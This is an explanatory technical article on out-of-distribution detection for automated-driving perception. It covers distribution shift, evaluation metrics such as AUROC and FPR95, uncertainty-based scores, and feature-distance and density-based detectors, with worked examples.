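# Out-of-distribution detection in driving perception and its failure on near-distribution inputs

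## What does it mean for a road scene to lie outside a model's training distribution?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognising, while a machine-learning system is running, that an input differs from the system's training data. In automated driving, the system is usually a perception model, a neural network that turns camera, lidar or radar data into objects, lanes or labelled pixels. The network returns an answer for every input, and *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk, 2025) notes that its answers on unknown objects are often both wrong and highly confident. A detector, or monitor, is a program that raises an alarm in such cases so that the vehicle can slow down, hand over to a driver or stop. The vehicle's response to the alarm is called the fallback.

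A semantic segmentation model assigns every pixel of a camera image to a class such as road, car or person. Suppose such a model is trained on Cityscapes, a collection of street images presented in *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues, 2016). Cordts and colleagues recorded the images from a moving vehicle in 50 cities, most of them German, in spring, summer and fall, and deliberately avoided heavy rain and snow. Of the 5,000 finely labelled images, 2,975 are for training. The benchmark uses 19 classes and leaves out those that were too rare.

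The 2,975 images are a sample from the training distribution, which is roughly all the street scenes that this camera would record in such cities, seasons and weather. A new image from this distribution is still familiar, or in-distribution, even though it wasn't in the sample. Familiar images still vary a good deal. Cordts and colleagues found that a network scored 3.8 percentage points better on images from the end of the year than on the whole test set, and they suspect that the softer light of cloudy fall days was the reason.

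Now the car drives into light fog. Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2017), in *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data*, constructed this case by adding artificial fog to Cityscapes images. In their optical model the camera records at each pixel x a mixture of scene and fog:

I(x) = R(x) · t(x) + L · (1 − t(x))

Here R is the light of the clear scene, L is the light that the atmosphere adds, and t is the fraction of the scene's light that gets through. This fraction shrinks with distance as t = exp(−βℓ), where ℓ is the distance in metres and β is the thickness of the fog. Visibility is the distance at which t falls to 5%, which is 2.996/β, and fog is defined as a visibility below 1 km. At a visibility of 600 m, 78% of the light from a car 50 m ahead reaches the camera. In dense fog with a β of 0.06, as in *Semantic Understanding of Foggy Scenes with Purely Synthetic Data* (2019),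 visibility is 50 m and 5% of the light from the same car reaches the camera.

Sakaridis and colleagues could reuse the Cityscapes labels for the foggy copies because the contents of the street had not changed. This is covariate shift, a change in how the scene looks while the correct labels stay the same. In the notation of *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025), the input distribution P(X) differs between training and use, while P(Y|X), the distribution of labels given the input, does not. Nightfall has the same effect on a model trained only on daytime images, and so does a camera that starts to blur.

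Semantic shift is a change in what is present in a scene. For example, a lost tyre in the lane may fit none of a network's 19 classes, but the network must still assign one of them to each of the tyre's pixels, so any label it chooses is wrong. Pinggera and colleagues (2016) staged such scenes with 37 types of obstacle in *Lost and Found*. The recordings share the lighting, camera settings and region of Cityscapes, so the obstacle is almost the only new thing in them. New classes also appear after training has ended. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of electric scooters, which many datasets lack and whose riders a model would generally classify as pedestrians.

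Both definitions have unclear boundaries. At a visibility of 50 m, only about 0.25% of the light from a car 100 m away reaches the camera, so the inherited label "car" marks something barely visible in the foggy image. A distribution also describes a population of images, while a detector receives one image at a time. A slightly hazy image could come from a dull morning in the Cityscapes recordings or from the edge of a fog bank. The detector in a vehicle has to classify it from the image alone, without the benchmark designer's knowledge of its source.

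### The training distribution and the operational design domain

A manufacturer also specifies the conditions in which its system is to operate, called the operational design domain (ODD). Under the industry standard SAE J3016, which Abrecht and colleagues quote, an ODD can restrict the environment, the geography, the time of day and the kind of road or traffic. An ODD might cover urban streets in Germany in daylight, without heavy rain or snow. It describes the world in human concepts, whereas the training distribution describes sensor inputs. Abrecht and colleagues argue that an ODD can only be a coarse description, because the possible combinations at the pixel level are practically infinite.

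A scene can therefore satisfy every written attribute and still be unfamiliar to the model, like the tyre on a dry German street at noon. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, make the same point with traffic signs. Unlike a Chinese sign, a rare European sign lies inside the ODD of a car for the European market, but it appears in only a few training images, so the model may never have learned it.

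Training data can also include scenes outside the system's operational design domain (ODD). In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) studied a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. Only 7,868 of the 12,212 available training images, about 64%, lay inside the written ODD. They removed the others before training, because the network would otherwise have become familiar with thousands of views from which the system was not meant to land. Similarly, if developers added motorway recordings to the training data of a city-driving system, motorway scenes would be familiar to the model but still outside the system's ODD.

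Dario and colleagues write that the training distribution and the ODD are unrelated in theory, but they draw the training distribution as a region inside the ODD because developers generally write the ODD first and then collect data to represent it, as safety authorities recommend. This reasonably describes what developers intend, though Dario and colleagues' own dataset did not match it.

Their experiment also shows why checking the ODD cannot replace checking the image. The ODD monitor compared the aircraft's position and attitude with the permitted approach path. Adding fog, blur, noise or excess brightness to the test images left position and attitude unchanged, so the monitor could not detect the difference. The written ODD excluded fog, but the dataset contained no weather record to compare with that clause. A monitor can enforce a written condition only if an instrument on board can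 measure it.

### What "near" refers to

An OOD input is called near-distribution, or near-OOD, if it closely resembles the training data, and far-OOD if it plainly differs. Researchers measure resemblance in different ways, which sometimes give different results.

The best-known definition comes from image classification. *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark that compares detectors on common data, counts a dataset as near-OOD if it differs from the training data only by semantic shift, and as far-OOD if it also has an obvious covariate shift. By this definition, a tyre in clear weather is near-OOD and a tyre in dense fog is far-OOD. Fog alone does not make a street scene OOD, because the benchmark requires OOD inputs to share no labels with the training data, and a foggy street still has all the old labels.

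Their rule also doesn't guarantee that a near class resembles a known one. FashionMNIST, a set of clothing pictures, counts as near to MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, because its images share the digits' plain background style. The same pictures count as far from CIFAR-10, a set of general object photographs. Similarity between classes is a separate idea, which Tamang and colleagues illustrate with a fox shown to a classifier of cats and dogs. On the road, the scooter rider who passes for a pedestrian is closer to the fox example than the tyre is.

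"Near" can also mean that the scene's appearance has changed only slightly. For fog, the change can be measured in metres of visibility. For an object lost on the road, the natural measure is perhaps the share of the image it covers. By that measure, a tyre is a very small change, however unfamiliar its class.

A third usage refers to features, the list of numbers by which an inner layer of a network represents an input. Two images are near if their lists are close together, so nearness depends on the network. Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, took features from several vision foundation models, which are large, broadly pre-trained image networks, and estimated how densely the Cityscapes training images populate each part of the feature space. They set the threshold so that 95% of ordinary Cityscapes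 images passed. With the same method of density estimation, 36% of the lightly fogged images passed using features from one network, Grounding DINO, and 88% of the same images passed using features from another, DINOv2. The fogged images were therefore much easier to separate from clear ones in Grounding DINO's feature space. A claim that detectors miss near inputs is incomplete unless it specifies the kind of nearness.

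### Scores, thresholds and scale

Detectors differ greatly in how they work, but they all compute an OOD score s(x) for the input x and raise an alarm when s(x) exceeds a threshold τ. (Some researchers, including Keser and colleagues, reverse the scale, so that a high score means the input is familiar and a low score raises the alarm.) Dario and colleagues built about the simplest detector possible. It measures the brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges in an image, compares each value with its usual range in the training images, and flags the image if any value is extreme. Fog should change several of these values because it reduces contrast, but a distant tyre would barely change them.

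The input x can be a whole image, a detected object or a single pixel. A whole-image detector gives each camera frame one score, which suits fog because fog alters most of the frame. An object-level detector scores each box the perception model draws around an object, so an obstacle without a box gets no score. A pixel-level detector scores every pixel, producing a map that can outline the tyre. Researchers often call pixel-level detection anomaly segmentation, although Shoeb and colleagues reserve "anomaly" for atypical examples of a known class, such as an unusual type of vehicle.

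When evaluators score a detector pixel by pixel, large objects dominate the result, so missing a small obstacle has almost no effect on the score. Evaluators therefore also group neighbouring flagged pixels into components and compare these with the real objects. The benchmark *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (2021) drops predicted components of fewer than 50 pixels from its obstacle test before making this comparison.

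### AUROC and FPR95

Suppose that an invented whole-image detector scores 100 familiar images and 100 OOD images as follows.

| OOD score | Familiar images | OOD images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0–0.2 | 50 | 5 |
| 0.2–0.4 | 30 | 10 |
| 0.4–0.6 | 15 | 15 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 4 | 30 |
| 0.8–1.0 | 1 | 40 |

A lower threshold catches more OOD images but produces more false alarms. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises performance over all thresholds. It equals the probability that a random OOD input scores as more unfamiliar than a random familiar one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. One way to compute it is to pair every OOD image with every familiar image, which gives 10,000 pairs here. Each of the 40 OOD images in the top band outranks 99 familiar images and ties with one, which counts as half a win. The wins across all bands total 8,977.5, and dividing by 10,000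 gives an AUROC of about 0.90.

A vehicle has to run at a particular threshold, and FPR95 is the false positive rate at the threshold that gives a 95% true positive rate. The word "positive" can be confusing here. In whole-image work, including Yang and colleagues' and Keser and colleagues', the familiar images are the positives, so the false positives are OOD images that pass as familiar, which are missed alarms. In the table, 95% of the familiar images pass at a threshold of 0.6, and so do 5 + 10 + 15 OOD images, which gives an FPR95 of 30%.

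In anomaly segmentation, the OOD pixels are the positives. Shoeb and colleagues and *Unmasking Anomalies in Road-Scene Segmentation* (2023) both pick the threshold at which the detector finds 95% of them, then count the normal pixels it flags, which are false alarms. If the table listed pixels instead of images, the threshold would have to fall to 0.2, and the detector would flag 30 + 15 + 4 + 1 normal pixels, an FPR95 of 50%. Both calculations use the same scores and give the same AUROC, which does not depend on which group counts as positive.

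Real pixel data are also far less balanced than the data in the table. A tyre might cover 2,000 pixels of a two-megapixel image. Even a detector with an FPR95 of 1% would flag about 20,000 pixels of road, wall and sky along with 1,900 pixels of tyre. Its precision, the share of flagged pixels that are OOD, would be less than one in eleven. For this reason, Shoeb and colleagues prefer the area under the precision-recall curve to AUROC.

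Both literatures use the *Lost and Found* recordings, which makes the two conventions easy to confuse. The lowest FPR95 that Keser and colleagues report on them is 16%, the share of images from the obstacle recordings that would have passed without an alarm. Among the published methods that Shoeb and colleagues compare on a filtered version of the same recordings, the lowest is 1.45%, the share of harmless pixels that would have set off an alarm. Converting one figure into the other requires the underlying scores.

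## Can a perception model's own uncertainty reveal unfamiliar inputs?

The cheapest place to look for an OOD score is the output that the perception model computes anyway. For each pixel or object, a classification network first produces one number per known class, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the K logits z₁ to z_K into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Softmax gives each class a probability, the probabilities add up to 1, and the class with the largest one becomes the label. A monitor can catch an unfamiliar input from this output alone if the network spreads its probability over many classes. However, softmax has no entry for "none of these", so a lost tyre can come out as 97% road.

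### Scores from a single output

The simplest uncertainty score is one minus the maximum softmax probability, s(x) = 1 − max p_k. If the model assigns a pixel a 60% probability of being road and 40% of being sidewalk, the score is 0.4. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) calls this the most common approach of its kind and notes that it remains competitive with much more elaborate ones.

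Entropy takes all the probabilities into account:

H(p) = −Σ_k p_k log₂ p_k

Entropy is 0 bits when one class has all the probability, and 4.25 bits when 19 classes share it equally. A pixel with 60% probability on one class and 40% on another has an entropy of 0.97 bits. If the 40% were spread evenly over the other 18 classes, the maximum softmax probability would still be 60%, but the entropy would rise to 2.64 bits.

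Softmax also throws something away. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so logits of 12, 6 and 5 give the same result as logits of 3, −3 and −4, with 99.7% for the first class in both cases. The maximum logit score, s(x) = −max z_k, keeps the difference and comes to −12 for the first set and −3 for the second. The energy score does much the same with a sum over all classes:

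s(x) = −ln Σ_k exp(z_k)

Here it gives −12.003 and −3.003. With 19 classes, the two scores differ by at most ln 19, or about 2.9, and the difference is largest when several logits are nearly equal. Both scores rely on familiar inputs producing larger logits. They often do, but the usual training objective depends only on the probabilities, so it doesn't force the logits to be larger overall for familiar inputs.

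All four scores need one pass through the network and a little arithmetic per pixel, so their cost on a vehicle is negligible.

### Repeated predictions

A single output doesn't show whether another network, equally good on the training data, would have produced the same one. Two older methods address this by producing several outputs for each image.

Dropout randomly switches off some of a network's units at each training step. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on after training. The vehicle runs the same image through the network T times, with a different random set of units off each time, and averages the T sets of probabilities. A deep ensemble is a group of M networks trained separately on the same data from different random starting weights. The vehicle runs the image through each network and averages the results.

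Both methods multiply the computation by the number of predictions, and an ensemble also multiplies the memory. Suppose a segmentation network needs 40 milliseconds per image and the camera delivers 20 images a second. Ten dropout passes in a row take 400 milliseconds, during which eight new images arrive and a car at 50 km/h travels about 5.6 metres. Running the passes in parallel saves time but needs more hardware. *Energy-Aware NECO for Single-Pass Pixel-wise Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Segmentation* (2026) and *Mimir* (2025), a paper on driving planners, both give this overhead as a reason to look for alternatives.

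A partial remedy is to repeat only part of the network. *GroupEnsemble* (Yang, Popović and colleagues, 2026), a paper with several authors at Mercedes-Benz, does this for object detectors that first encode the image and then search it with a set of learned "queries", each of which may find an object. The method encodes the image once, then runs several groups of queries through the second stage in parallel, with no exchange between the groups. Each group returns a complete list of objects, and the spread among matching boxes measures the uncertainty. On street scenes, including artificially fogged ones, the method performed about as well as Monte Carlo dropout. Combining the two beat a deep ensemble on some measures, with much less computation.

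### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

With several answers for one image, a monitor can split the uncertainty into two parts. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity in the data themselves, as when a distant figure could be a pedestrian or a cyclist. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited knowledge of the right model, and more training data can reduce it. If p̄ is the average of the members' probabilities, then

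H(p̄) = average of H(p) over the members + I

The left side is the total uncertainty. The first term on the right is the aleatoric part, the average entropy of the individual members' predictions. The remaining term, I, is the epistemic part, also called mutual information. It is zero when all members give the same probabilities and grows as their probabilities diverge.

Take an ensemble of two members and two classes, "person" and "rider".

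| Member A (person / rider) | Member B (person / rider) | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 50% / 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| 100% / 0% | 0% / 100% | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| 99% / 1% | 99% / 1% | 0.08 bits | 0.08 bits | 0 bits |

In the top row, both members give predictions that treat the figure as ambiguous. In the middle row, each gives a confident prediction but the two disagree, which suggests that the training data did not determine the answer. The averaged prediction is 50/50 in both rows, so total entropy alone cannot distinguish them.

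The bottom row is the dangerous case because both networks can be confidently wrong. Suppose the object is someone on an electric scooter, the correct label is "rider", and neither network's training data included scooters. Both networks respond to the upright posture and output "person". The total uncertainty is 0.08 bits, the same as for a correct answer given with the same confidence, so no threshold on any of the three quantities can separate the wrong answer from a correct one. The networks are likely to make the same mistakes because they share their training images and usually their architecture.

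### Evidence from a single pass

Evidential methods try to get a similar distinction from one network in one pass. Barbarit--Gaboriau, Laghmara and colleagues (2026), in *Ev-YOLO*, applied the idea to YOLOv8, a fast and widely used object detector. In place of a probability for each class, their network outputs two non-negative amounts of evidence, e for the class and ê against it. The probability p and the uncertainty u follow from these:

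p = (e + 1) / (e + ê + 2)

u = 2 / (e + ê + 2)

With 9 units of evidence for each of two classes, the probability p is 0.5 and the uncertainty u is 0.1. With no evidence, p is still 0.5 but u is 1. The network can therefore represent the difference between an object that resembles two classes and one that resembles nothing it has learned.

The same scheme applies to the box's position. YOLOv8 predicts the distance to each edge of a box as probabilities over 16 intervals, or bins. The evidential version assigns evidence e_k to each bin and computes the uncertainty u = K/S, where K is the number of bins and S is the total evidence plus K. An edge with no evidence has S = 16 and u = 1, and an edge with 144 units of evidence has S = 160 and u = 0.1.

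The method adds little computation on the vehicle, because only the last layers change. Its weakness is that the training objective penalises evidence for wrong answers only on training images. Whether the network assigns low evidence to an unfamiliar object depends on how it generalises, which the objective can't guarantee.

### How uncertainty behaves when conditions change

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) is the standard early test. It examines calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. If a network labels 1,000 pixels with 90% confidence and gets 700 right, its confidence is 20 percentage points too high. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of this gap across groups of predictions with similar confidence, weighted by group size.

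Ovadia and colleagues trained image classifiers on ordinary photographs and tested them on copies with 16 kinds of distortion at five strengths. The ECE across all the distorted CIFAR-10 test sets was as follows.

| Method | Median ECE | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax | 0.127 | 0.288 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 |
| Ensemble of 10 | 0.037 | 0.110 |

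Temperature scaling divides all logits by a single number, chosen so that confidence matches accuracy on familiar validation images. It helped under mild distortion and much less under strong distortion. Calibration worsened with growing shift for every method, but least for the ensembles. Five members gave most of the benefit. Widening a single network did not give the same benefit, so the ensemble's advantage did not come simply from its size. A form of dropout that uses less compute by repeating only the last layer did worse than plain softmax on the shifted images.

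These were photographs of single objects, and more recent tests on street scenes have given less consistent results. *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* (2026) reports that on Cityscapes images with added noise, blur, brightness changes, compression and fog, ensembles improved the segmentation but did not reliably correct the calibration, and the outcome depended on how the members' outputs were combined. *Extracting Uncertainty Estimates from Mixtures of Experts for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) compared ensembles with networks that combine several specialised branches, using corrupted images from A2D2, another driving dataset. The ensembles often had lower calibration error, but the branched networks were better at being uncertain where they were wrong.

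Real bad weather gives a similarly mixed result. *Semantic Prism* (2026) tested models trained on Cityscapes, without adaptation, on 406 images of fog, night, rain and snow from the ACDC dataset. The paper's own model had an ECE of 8.5%, and two others had 10.6% and 12.1%. Maximum softmax probability still separated the paper's own model's wrong pixels from its correct ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.89. A purpose-built risk score raised this to 0.91, but some confident errors still received a low risk.

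*U-SEG* (Smith and Ferrie, 2026) is the broadest recent comparison of uncertainty methods on unfamiliar objects. It tested three kinds of network and 39 ways of producing predictions on Cityscapes and VIPER, a set of simulated street scenes. The 39 included Monte Carlo dropout, flipped and rescaled copies of the image, and earlier video frames, but not separately trained ensembles. In the object test, the monitor had to distinguish a street image from the same image with a foreign object added. Mutual information, which measures the epistemic part of the uncertainty, clearly performed best of 11 uncertainty measures, and repeated predictions often improved on a single prediction by a double-digit percentage.

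Using earlier frames worked especially well, but Smith and Ferrie attribute this partly to the experiment's design. The foreign object appeared only in the last frame, so comparing that frame with earlier ones revealed it. A real tyre would be visible in several frames as the car approached. When they trained models on real images and tested them on simulated ones, or vice versa, both calibration and the ability to identify badly segmented images collapsed in absolute terms, even where repeated predictions still outperformed a single one. Computing time grew roughly in proportion to the number of predictions.

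Object detectors add a difficulty because their uncertainty must be estimated for each box. Barbarit--Gaboriau and colleagues trained an evidential network and plain YOLOv8 on KITTI, a German driving dataset, then tested them without adaptation on two other driving datasets, nuScenes and MUSES, the second of which contains much bad weather. Detection accuracy, on a 100-point scale, fell from 86.3 on KITTI to 6.7 on MUSES for the evidential network and from 91.0 to 6.1 for YOLOv8. The evidential network's box uncertainty, u, still separated wrong boxes from correct ones, with an AUROC of 0.93 on KITTI and 0.95 on MUSES. Ordinary entropy over the same network's bins did slightly better on all three datasets, so the gain seems to come more from the evidential training than from the new formula for u.

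An AUROC of 0.95 beside an accuracy of 6.7 can overstate how well the network's uncertainty identifies its errors, because the AUROC covers only the boxes that the network drew. If it draws no box around a pedestrian in the rain, it gives no uncertainty estimate for that pedestrian. The evidential network was also better calibrated on MUSES, with an ECE of 0.001 against 0.154 for plain YOLOv8, but Barbarit--Gaboriau and colleagues warn that a general tendency towards low confidence accounts for part of this.

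How much a detector's uncertainty rises on unfamiliar inputs also depends on its architecture. *Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning* (2026) tested three detectors on non-driving images, first everyday photographs and then unusual renderings of the same kinds of object. On pictures of tattoos, Faster R-CNN's accuracy fell by about 76% and its average entropy nearly doubled, from 0.80 to 1.57. RT-DETRx's accuracy fell by about 69%, but its entropy barely changed, so a threshold that works for one detector may be useless for another.

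In end-to-end driving, a single network turns sensor data into a planned path, and the uncertainty is about that path. *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) used a planner that generates a distribution of possible paths for each situation. A simple rule based on the uncertainty of these paths raised the driving score in the CARLA simulator by 1.7%. This gain is small, and a better simulated driving score is not direct evidence that the planner would recognise unfamiliar conditions.

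### Doubt about the label and doubt about the input

Li and colleagues argue that such mixed results should be expected because the methods measure the wrong thing. A classifier's uncertainty is about which of the known labels applies, not whether the input comes from the training distribution. A classifier can therefore be uncertain about an input from the training distribution or confident about one from outside it.

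Familiar images can have high label uncertainty. Many pictures in ImageNet, a photograph collection with 1,000 classes in its standard version, show several objects, so more than one label is correct. Li and colleagues compared these ambiguous but familiar pictures with ImageNet-OOD, a set of pictures from classes outside those 1,000. Uncertainty scores separated the two groups with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Street images contain many similar cases, such as the pixels along the edge of a car or a figure half hidden by a van.

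A model can also have low uncertainty about the label of an out-of-distribution (OOD) image. Across 14 models, a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted more than 60% of OOD images on average. This held for maximum softmax probability, entropy, maximum logit and energy. On one group of OOD images, pictures of striped textures, the scores did no better than chance.

Entropy mixes the two kinds of uncertainty, but Li and colleagues argue that a monitor using the epistemic part alone could still miss unfamiliar objects. In their thought experiment, unlimited familiar data would make the model's correct parameters certain and eliminate epistemic uncertainty, yet foreign objects would still exist. They illustrated this with a classifier for aeroplanes, dogs and trucks that kept a range of plausible parameters instead of a single best set. More training images narrowed the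 range, and the classifier's OOD detection fell towards that of an ordinary classifier.

The argument is strongest for a model like that one, a single linear layer on fixed features, because the data can determine its parameters. Large networks can fit the same street scenes in many ways and may still disagree on other inputs, and Smith and Ferrie did find mutual information the most useful measure for foreign objects. But they trained their Cityscapes models on 2,975 images. If a manufacturer trained an ensemble on millions, its members would agree more often, perhaps also on objects that none of them had seen. Li and colleagues extend their criticism to feature distances, larger models and training with example outliers.

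Another defence accepts that uncertainty and unfamiliarity differ, but argues that a vehicle only needs to know whether it can rely on the label. *A Unified Benchmark for the Unknown Detection Capability of Deep Neural Networks* (Kim, Koo and Hwang, 2021) counts every input that the model gets wrong as unknown, including familiar ones, and Hodge and colleagues list model uncertainty and unsafe outputs among the things that OOD detection should identify. On this view, an alarm for a figure that might be a pedestrian or a cyclist is useful even though the scene is familiar, and raising no alarm in light fog is correct as long as the model still labels the street correctly.

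This defence is persuasive for changes in appearance, because the correct labels still exist and a model that stays accurate in haze should stay confident too. Li and colleagues themselves write that many applications would do better with a model that copes with mild covariate shift than with one that only flags it.

A confident label for the lost tyre is a failure whether the goal is to detect unfamiliar inputs or the model's own mistakes. The same is true of images such as those in ImageNet-OOD, because each one that passes as familiar is also an undetected error. A single score also does not serve both goals equally well. Kim and colleagues found that deep ensembles performed best overall, but every method they tested worked only for some kinds of unknown, and popular methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs could make the detection of ordinary mistakes worse. Smith and Ferrie similarly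 found that mutual information was best for detecting unfamiliar objects, whereas the average entropy of the individual predictions, which measures aleatoric uncertainty, was among the best measures for finding badly segmented images.

Even when label uncertainty rises on an unfamiliar input, it is an imperfect guide to danger. A 50/50 split between "person" and "rider" has the same entropy, 1 bit, as a 50/50 split between "road" and "person". In the first case, the car should slow down whichever label is right, but in the second, whether there is anyone to slow down for depends on which label is right.

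## How do detectors compare a new image with the training data?

A second family of detectors ignores the label and measures how far an image lies from the training images, or how common such images are among them. Comparing raw pixels works badly. If a car's camera records the same street from two positions half a metre apart, many edges fall on different pixels even though nothing unfamiliar has appeared. Most of these detectors therefore compare features, the numbers a network uses to represent an image. If a network uses 768 numbers, for example, each image is a point in a 768-dimensional space and the training set is a cloud of points. The methods differ mainly in how they describe the cloud.

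### Rebuilding the image

Reconstruction methods do work with pixels, but indirectly. An autoencoder is a network with a narrow middle. Its first half compresses an image x into a short code, and its second half rebuilds an image x̂ from the code. Developers train it on familiar images until the two are as similar as possible. The OOD score is the difference that remains, usually the mean squared error over the n pixel values:

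s(x) = (1/n) Σ_i (x_i − x̂_i)²

An autoencoder compresses an image into a code and reconstructs the image from it. The code is too short for an arbitrary image, so the network has to rely on regularities in the training images, such as grey road below and sky above. It should distort an image without these regularities. *DeepGuard* (2021) describes a driving monitor whose autoencoder learns from recordings of normal driving. A rising reconstruction error serves as a warning that the driving system may behave inconsistently.

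The length of the code is a compromise, because a long code lets the autoencoder copy almost anything, including a lost tyre, while a short one makes it blur familiar detail too. *Detecting Road Obstacles by Erasing Them* (2020) notes that an autoencoder of limited power is supposed to preserve a smooth road surface and alter the obstacles on it, but that this approach does not address textured surfaces.

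Averaging the error over the whole image also hides small objects. Suppose the squared error is 0.001 on ordinary pixels and 0.1 on a tyre that covers 2,000 pixels of a two-megapixel image. The tyre raises the average only to about 0.0011. A per-pixel error map would show the tyre clearly.

Another way to make unfamiliar objects disappear from the reconstruction is to rebuild the scene from its labels, as in *Detecting the Unexpected via Image Resynthesis* (2019). The segmentation model labels every pixel, a generative network generates a new street image from the label map alone, and a discrepancy network compares this image with the camera image. If the segmentation model labels the tyre as road, the generative network puts road there, and the discrepancy network should detect that the tyre is missing. It has to ignore harmless differences, such as a change in a parked car's colour. *Pixel-wise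 Anomaly Detection in Complex Driving Scenes* (2021) finds that performance depends heavily on the quality of the segmentation and generative networks.

Resynthesis reveals an object only if its wrong label makes the regenerated image visibly different from the original. A scooter rider labelled as a pedestrian would probably be redrawn as a pedestrian, so the two images would differ much less than when a tyre disappears.

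*SegmentMeIfYouCan* also describes road inpainting, which needs the road's location but not a label map. The method repaints the road patch by patch, and a discrepancy network compares the result with the original. Road markings and varied surfaces make the repainting imperfect, so treating every visible difference as an obstacle produces false alarms.

### Distance from the average

The simplest description of a cloud of training features is its centre. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a new image's features are from that centre, relative to the spread of the training data in that direction. It therefore accounts for the cloud's shape, which ordinary distance ignores.

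Suppose two uncorrelated features have a mean of (0, 0) and variances of 4 and 0.25. The squared Mahalanobis distance is then the sum of the two squared deviations from the mean, each divided by that feature's variance.

| Point | Ordinary distance | Squared Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 3 | 3² / 4 = 2.25 |
| (0, 1.5) | 1.5 | 1.5² / 0.25 = 9 |

The second point is closer to the mean in ordinary distance but more unusual, because it lies three standard deviations away while the first point lies one and a half. The ranking reverses because the first feature varies widely among familiar images and the second feature hardly varies.

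Features can also vary together. If both variances are 1 and the correlation is 0.9, the point (1, 1) has a squared distance of about 1.05, but (1, −1) has one of 20. Neither 1 nor −1 is unusual alone, but the combination is, because the two features usually rise and fall together in the training data.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, turned this distance into an OOD score for classifiers. They compute the mean feature list μ_c of each class c in the training data and one covariance matrix Σ, which records the variances and correlations of the features around their class means. The score of a new image with features f is its squared distance from the closest class:

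s(x) = min_c (f − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ_c)

The formula treats each class as a Gaussian distribution, the multidimensional version of a bell curve, and assumes all the distributions have the same shape. Lee and colleagues justify this by showing that a classifier built from such distributions gives class probabilities of the same form as softmax. They also found that labelling test images by the closest class mean was about as accurate as using the network's ordinary output.

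That supports the assumption but doesn't prove it, because clusters of many shapes can have well-separated means. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) tested a classifier's features statistically and found that those of each class departed significantly from a Gaussian distribution.

Lee and colleagues improved the score by combining distances from several layers of the network. Early layers retain details of the image's appearance that the last layer may drop because they don't help to separate the classes. They also changed each image very slightly to reduce its distance, which separated familiar and OOD images further in their experiments. This step requires a backward pass through the network for every image.

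### Nearest neighbours

Sun and colleagues avoid any assumption about the cloud's shape by keeping the training points themselves. They scale every feature list to length 1, measure the distance from the new image's point z to each training point, and sort the distances. The score is the distance to the k-th nearest training point z₍ₖ₎:

s(x) = ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖

With k = 1, an image gets a low score if it is near just one training image, even an odd one such as a mislabelled or damaged frame. Raising k to 50 means that an image needs 50 training images nearby to get a low score.

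The score is closely related to density. If a ball of radius r around z contains k of the n training points, the density there is roughly

p(z) ≈ k / (n · V(r))

where V(r) is the ball's volume. A larger radius therefore means a lower density. On a flat map, doubling the distance to the 50th neighbour implies a quarter of the density. Sun and colleagues prove that a threshold on the k-th distance amounts to the best possible decision under the estimated density, provided that OOD inputs are equally likely anywhere that familiar ones are rare. Slight fog or a new kind of scooter need not satisfy this condition, because such inputs may gather close to the familiar ones.

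Scaling to length 1 was essential. Familiar images tend to produce feature lists with larger magnitudes than OOD images do, so even two familiar points can lie far apart before scaling. In the ImageNet experiments, leaving out this step raised the share of OOD images that passed as familiar by about 61 percentage points.

Sun and colleagues got nearly the same detection performance by storing only a random 1% of the training set. For a million lists of 2,048 numbers, at four bytes each, that would cut storage from about 8 gigabytes to 82 megabytes. In a driving dataset, though, a random sample could leave out rare but legitimate scenes, which the detector would then treat as unfamiliar.

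Keser and colleagues also tested two comparisons for whole street images that need less computation. One averages the similarity between the new feature list and every training list, and the other compares the new list only with the mean of the training lists. The second takes the same time however large the training set is, but it represents all the training lists by a single direction.

### Modelling the density

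Another option is to fit a formula for the density p(f) to the training features and use s(x) = −log p(f) as the score. A Gaussian mixture model adds K Gaussian clouds together:

p(f) = Σ_k π_k · N(f | μ_k, Σ_k)

N(f | μ_k, Σ_k) is the density of a cloud with mean μ_k and covariance Σ_k, and π_k is the share of the training data that belongs to it. K is the number of clouds, not classes. Fitting the clouds requires no labels, because the procedure alternates between estimating which images belong to which cloud and updating the clouds. Keser and colleagues chose K with the Akaike information criterion, which balances goodness of fit against the number of parameters.

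An example with one feature, brightness, shows the benefit of using a mixture of Gaussians. Suppose half of the training images come from dark tunnels, with values clustered around 0, and half from open roads, with values clustered around 10. Each cluster has a variance of 1. A single Gaussian fitted to all the images has a mean of 5 and a variance of 26, so it gives its highest density to an image with the value 5, although hardly any training images have values near 5. A mixture of two Gaussians gives that image a density about 134,000 times lower than at the centre of either cluster.

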